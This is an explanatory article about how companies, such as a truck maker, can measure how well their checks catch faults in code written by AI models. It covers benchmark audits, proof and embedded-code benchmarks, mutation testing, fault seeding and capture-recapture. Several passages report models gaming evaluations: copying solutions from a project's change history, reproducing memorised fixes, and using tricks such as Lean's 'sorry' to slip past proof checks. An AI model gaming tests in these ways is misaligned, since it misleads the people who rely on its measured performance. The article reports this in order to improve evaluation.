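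## How to measure checking as models improve

A truck maker learns from a repair shop's report that one fault escaped every check, but not how many others did. To estimate that number before release, the company needs to know how often its code model makes a fault and what share of those faults its checks catch. Both figures can change whenever the supplier updates the model. Developers usually judge a new model by its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of automatically marked tasks. That score becomes less useful as models approach 100%, and it doesn't measure a company's own checks.

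### Why a fixed benchmark stops informing

Suppose two models succeed on shares p₁ and p₂ of all tasks. To tell them apart, each model has to attempt about this many:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference that doesn't exist to 5% (95% confidence), and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that does (80% power). In each row below, the better model fails half as often as the other:

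| Success rates | Tasks needed per model |
|---|---|
| 90% and 95% | 430 |
| 99% and 99.5% | 4,700 |
| 99.9% and 99.95% | 47,000 |

Giving both models the same tasks can reduce these numbers somewhat, but most coding benchmarks are far too small for the second row. SWE-bench Verified, which developers long used to compare models, has 500 tasks. A model that solves 99% of them would fail about five, and one that solves 99.5% would fail two or three. That difference could easily be due to chance.

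Mistakes in the answer key make a larger benchmark unreliable too. If the key is wrong on 1% of 4,700 tasks, it rejects correct answers to 47 of them. The 99.5% model makes only about 24 real mistakes, so two-thirds of its recorded failures come from the key. If the 99% model saw the expected answers to those 47 tasks during training and repeats them, it scores 99%, while the better model scores 98.5%.

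Something like this happened with SWE-bench Verified. Each task gives a model a problem report from an open-source Python project, and hidden tests decide whether its change fixes the problem. Three experts had reviewed every task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, of 138 tasks that one of the company's models often failed. At least six engineers examined each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 82 (59.4%). Those 82 tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the best model at the time failed 19% of it.

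In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. One set required a function named `get_annotation`, which was not in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. Yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its reasoning included a parameter it recalled from the project's release notes, and the hidden tests required that parameter. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory.

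### Tests that accept wrong code

OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% within eight months. OpenAI then reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

Some of those tasks had tests that were too weak, so an incomplete fix could pass. Engineers chose this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark, while a review led by AI agents chose it in 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of 100 random tasks, found that weak tests were the most common problem. One task was to let people register on a website with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supplied one. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the data company Datacurve found wrong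 verdicts in about a third of the SWE-Bench Pro attempts it reviewed.

Models can also pass tests without solving the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied the solution from the project's change history. Proof benchmarks have a similar problem, and Bursuc and colleagues had to screen for tricks such as `sorry`, which makes Lean accept a gap in a proof. They also withheld unit tests from the models, because a model that sees the tests can easily write code that passes only those tests.

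Suppose the only tests for the steering-fluid warning are that the lamp is on after 300 LOW readings and off after 299. A function that ignores the sensor and lights the lamp on its 300th call passes both. In a truck, it would turn the lamp on 3 seconds after every start, regardless of the fluid level.

Much wrong code passes weak tests without being designed to. Amrollahi and colleagues cite a project that added tests to HumanEval, an older benchmark of short Python functions, and found that about a third of the solutions that had passed were wrong. They also examined six real faults in Python libraries that the libraries' own tests had missed. One function was supposed to list every rearrangement of a list in which each item moves to a new place. It compared each candidate with a sorted copy of the list instead of the list itself. The two are identical if the list is already sorted, so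 the fault appears only with an unsorted list.

### What happens when a benchmark also asks for proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks should require proofs as well as tests, and they measured how often models could supply them. They used two sets of small tasks in Lean, Verina and VeriBench. For each task, a model received a specification and wrote a function. The function then went through up to four steps:

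1. Lean checks that the code compiles, with up to three retries.
2. The task's tests run.
3. The model makes up to 50 attempts to prove that the function meets the specification.
4. If it fails, it makes up to 50 attempts to prove the opposite, by finding a permitted input that gives a wrong result.

The table gives the number of functions with each outcome:

| Outcome | Verina, Claude Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Claude Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
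|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 37 | 45 | 32 | 57 |
| Failed a test | 10 | 8 | 61 | 52 |
| Proved correct | 29 | 35 | 1 | 1 |
| Proved wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passed the tests, no proof either way | 113 | 101 | 59 | 43 |
| Total | 189 | 189 | 153 | 153 |

On Verina, Claude wrote 142 functions that passed the tests but proved only 29 of them correct. The other 113 may still be correct, because many correct programs are hard to prove correct and Claude only failed to find a proof in 50 attempts. The Amrollahi team found no mistakes in the unproved functions it inspected and accepts that most of them are probably right. No model proved any function wrong either, but this is weak evidence because doing so required guessing a bad input and then proving that the result violated the specification.

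The number of unproved functions therefore measures how much code lacks a proof, not how much is faulty. A company can use it to decide where to spend its reviewers' time. These results don't show that tests let through many wrong programs, at least for functions this small.

The newest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, ran on only 20 Verina tasks. It passed the tests on all of them, but the proof rate stayed below 10%, or at most one task. Since then, Claude has proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, so current models would probably leave far fewer functions without a verdict.

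### Benchmarks for embedded code

Python and Lean benchmarks leave out sensors, timing and hardware, but several newer benchmarks cover them. *EmbedAgent* (2025) ran AI-written programs in a simulator and found that language models did poorly even on basic embedded tasks. The best score on a larger benchmark is now 98.2%.

That benchmark comes from *EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) and has 598 tasks for four microcontrollers, the small chips that control embedded devices. A simulator runs the same compiled program that would go onto the real chip, with simulated sensors, displays and radio links. Hidden tests change the inputs at set times and check the outputs. For example, a test could set a temperature sensor to 31 °C, press a button a second later, and then check that the display shows 31 and the alarm lamp is lit.

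To check whether the simulator was realistic, the team ran 60 programs on real boards. The results matched the simulator's for 59. The exception was a program that read only two of a compass chip's three measurements. According to the chip's datasheet, the readings should then freeze, as they did in the simulator, but the cheap copy of the chip on the real board kept updating them.

GPT-6.1 Sol got the top score, failing about 11 tasks. Distinguishing it from a model that scores 99% would take about 3,400 tasks, so the benchmark could barely measure further improvement even in the month it appeared. GPT-6.1 Sol also wrote the tasks, the reference programs and the hidden tests, which another model reviewed. If it interprets an unclear sentence the same way when writing a task as when solving one, its score is too high.

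The study also compared three kinds of feedback. Across eight models, agents that could only compile their code passed 79.9% of tasks. Letting them run the code and read its printed output raised this only to 80.8%, but letting them change the simulated inputs as well raised it to 89.1%. In one case, an agent's program never switched a light sensor into ultraviolet mode, so it always printed an ultraviolet reading of zero. Zero is normal indoors, and the agent noticed the fault only after it raised the simulated ultraviolet light.

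Even with these tools, agents missed faults for familiar reasons. Zhao and colleagues examined 501 failures and found that in 43%, the agent's own simulation had shown the fault but the agent overlooked it. In another 35%, the agent had tried only normal inputs.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Skilled AI Agents for Embedded and IoT Systems Development*, tested every program on real hardware, which took people about 100 hours. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote programs for 42 tasks on each of three boards. These are the numbers that worked on the first attempt:

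| Help given to the model | Arduino | ESP-IDF | Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 26 | 24 |
| Notes written by a language model | 39 | 26 | 19 |
| Notes written by human experts | 41 | 40 | 39 |

The columns are the software platforms on the three boards. The last row is probably strong evidence for giving a code model expert knowledge. But the experts wrote their notes after seeing how the model had failed on these same tasks, so the notes may help less with new ones. Sonnet 4.5 is also more than a year old.

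*Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development* (García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues, 2026) uses five control tasks that centre on missing and outdated sensor readings. In the easiest, a program must switch a pump on when the level in a tank falls below 30, switch it off when the level rises above 80, and leave it unchanged in between. The pump must also stop if no valid reading arrives for a second. An agent can easily test the two limits but forget the range between them or the timeout, and then wrongly conclude that its program works. GPT-5.4 passed in 14 of 15 runs when it had to rely on its own tests. The team calculated that, with 15 runs per model, the study could reliably distinguish a model that succeeds half the time from another only if their success rates differed by about 44 percentage points.

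Small samples also distort a result from a much larger benchmark. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,142 embedded programming tasks, 610 of which ask a model to adapt a function to another operating system. Only one task involves moving code from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread, and one of the six models solved it. The paper reports this as an average success rate of 17% and describes the direction as the hardest.

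Huang and colleagues scored newly written functions by their similarity to a reference, without running them. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.71 out of 1. Such a score can be as misleading as the rule-violation counts at AUMOVIO. The steering-fluid function with the 8-bit counter differs from the repaired version by only one type, so it would score close to 1 if the repaired version were the reference. A correct function with a different design could score much lower.

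These benchmarks share a limitation that better engineering can't remove. A hidden test is fair only if it checks something specified in the task description. García-Carrasco and colleagues make this a design principle, and OpenAI counts tasks that break it as flawed. But if the description specifies what the pump should do when readings stop, the hardest part of the steering-fluid problem is already solved. A benchmark could instead leave a gap on purpose and score whether the model asks about it, but none of these four does.

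### Mutation testing

EmbedGym also measures how reliable checks are, which is rare. Earlier benchmarks accepted a program if it compiled or if its printed output looked right. Of the programs these methods would have accepted, 25% to 39% failed EmbedGym's tests. A company can evaluate its own checks similarly by running them on code with known faults.

Mutation testing does this for a set of tests. A tool makes one small change to the program, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, and runs the tests. If a test fails, the tests have detected the change. The tool then restores the program and tries another change. Here are five changes to the repaired steering-fluid function, checked with the two tests from before (lamp on after 300 LOW readings, off after 299):

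| Change | Detected? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp lights when the counter is above 300, not at 300 | Yes | The counter stops at 300, so the lamp never lights |
| Lamp lights at 299 | Yes | The lamp is on one call too early |
| An OK reading no longer resets the counter | No | Neither test includes an OK reading |
| A missing reading counts as LOW | No | Neither test includes a missing reading |
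| Counter stops at 301 instead of 300 | No | The lamp behaves exactly as before |

No test of the lamp can detect the last change, so the team should leave it out. The score is then two out of four. A third test, with 200 LOW readings, one OK reading and 200 more LOW readings, would raise the score to three. The change to missing readings needs a new requirement before anyone can write a test for it.

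In a real program, the tool makes thousands of changes, and people have to identify the ones that don't affect its behavior. A code model can do much of that work. As with coverage, a high score is good evidence only if the tests' expected results come from the requirements.

The changes are also mostly slips, like the 8-bit counter. A tool that swaps symbols will rarely reproduce a misunderstanding of what the driver needs, so a test suite could detect 95% of the changes and still miss most of the faults a strong code model makes.

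### Seeding faults

Fault seeding works for any kind of check, including human and AI review, and a team can also use it to estimate how many real faults remain. Suppose reviewers find 40 of 50 seeded faults, along with 8 real ones. If they find real faults at the same 80% rate, the code contained 8 / 0.8 = 10 real faults, and 2 are still there.

The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. If reviewers find only 20% of real faults, the code contained 8 / 0.2 = 40, and 32 remain. Chance matters much less. Reviewers found 40 of the 50 seeded faults, so their true catch rate for seeded faults is probably between 67% and 89%, which would put the estimated total of real faults between 9 and 12.

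Seeding more faults of the same kind therefore won't help much. It is better to seed several kinds and calculate a rate for each. In this invented example, half the seeded faults are slips and half are misreadings of a requirement:

| Kind of fault | Seeded | Seeded and found | Real faults found | Estimated real faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slips | 25 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Misreadings | 25 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
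| Both kinds, calculated together | 50 | 29 | 8 | 14 |

Estimating easy and hard faults separately gives a total of 24 real faults, of which 16 remain. Using a single overall detection rate gives 14, of which 6 remain, because the easy seeded faults make reviewers look better at finding hard faults than they are.

Realistic misreadings of a requirement are harder to seed than slips. To create one, an engineer could think of a plausible wrong interpretation of a requirement and have a code model implement it. The team should also include functions without seeded faults to measure false alarms, because otherwise an AI reviewer that flags everything would get a perfect score.

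### Capture and recapture

A team can also estimate the number of faults in software without seeding any, by having two reviewers work separately and counting how many faults both of them find. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. They catch some, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a later catch.

Suppose Anna finds 20 faults and Ben finds 15, including 10 that Anna also found. Ben has found half of Anna's faults. If he also found half of all the faults, his 15 are half of the total, so there are 30. In general, the estimated total is the two reviewers' counts multiplied together, divided by the number of faults they both found. Anna and Ben have found 25 different faults between them, so about 5 remain.

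Shared blind spots make this estimate too low. Suppose a program contains 20 easy faults, each of which either reviewer finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, each of which either finds 10% of the time:

| | Easy faults | Hard faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the program | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by each reviewer | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Found by both | 16.2 | 0.2 | 16.4 |
| Found by neither | 0.2 | 16.2 | 16.4 |

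The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 16.4, or about 24 faults. The reviewers have found 23.6 between them, so the team would conclude that the code is almost free of faults even though 16 remain. The two lists overlap so much only because both reviewers found the easy faults. Lists from two AI reviewers based on similar models would probably overlap even more.

When checkers have different strengths, the estimate can be too high instead of too low. In the earlier example about combining checks, the solver finds slips and the engineer finds mainly misreadings. If a program has 50 faults of each kind, each checker finds 50 faults but only about 20 are found by both, so the estimate is about 124 instead of 100. An overestimate makes the company search more than it needs to, which is a much smaller problem than shipping 16 faults that nobody expected. With similar reviewers, a team should treat the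 estimate as a minimum, and if that minimum is already more faults than the team can accept, the code isn't ready.

### When the supplier updates the model

A new version of a code model may make different faults from the old one, so earlier measurements no longer apply. Under ISO 26262, a company would have to reconsider whether it can claim high confidence in detecting the model's errors. If a model also reviews the code, the company has to measure the reviewer again too. Until the company has the results, it can keep using the old version for safety-critical work if the supplier still offers it.

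The set of tasks needs renewing first. Galois' *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure* argues for hidden tasks that no model has seen in training, and for recording both whether a model passes and where its reasoning fails. Galois has an interest in this argument because it is building such benchmarks, but the audits of SWE-bench Verified support its point. For a carmaker, the changes its own engineers finished in the past few months are a good source of such tasks. The carmaker has to either replace the tasks after each use or make sure that the supplier doesn't keep them for training.

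A company is unlikely to write 4,700 new tasks for every model update. It can use far fewer if it chooses tasks that the current model often fails, because about 350 are enough to tell a 60% success rate from 70%. The result shows whether the new model is better at hard tasks, but not how often it introduces faults in everyday work.

AI can help produce the tasks. With the EmbedGym method, people spent an average of 4.6 minutes on each one, including a check on a real board, so 350 tasks would take about 27 hours. Engineers would still have to examine the tests carefully. When Zhao and colleagues developed 26 tasks for their first board, 52 of the 58 corrections were to the tests. Some tests had accepted programs that printed a fixed answer, and others had rejected correct programs because of small differences in timing.

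The team also needs new seeded faults, because reviewers learn to recognise the old ones and because the old ones are based on an older model's mistakes. Faults that recently escaped are the best templates, because every check has missed them at least once. After the repair shop reports the flickering sensor, the truck maker could seed the same mistake elsewhere, for example in a function that treats a missing signal from a door sensor as "closed". About 80 seeded faults before the update and 80 after it are enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 60%. Detecting a fall to 70% would take about 290 each time.

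Even these faults are a biased sample, because they include only the escaped faults that somebody has since found. Only data from vehicles in use can reveal the kinds of fault that nobody thought to seed. To use those data, a company has to record which model version wrote each function, how many hours the function has run, and which checks it passed. Without the hours, a new function with no reported faults looks safer than an old one with two, even if the new one has hardly run.

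Field data arrive late. If a truck reaches customers two years after a model wrote its code, and the supplier updates the model every three months, the first fault reports concern code from a model that is eight updates old. The company can still use these reports to test its estimates. Suppose it used capture-recapture to estimate that 5 faults remained at release, and drivers and repair shops have since reported 12. The company knows that its estimate was less than half the true number and can allow for a similar error when deciding whether code from the current model is ready.
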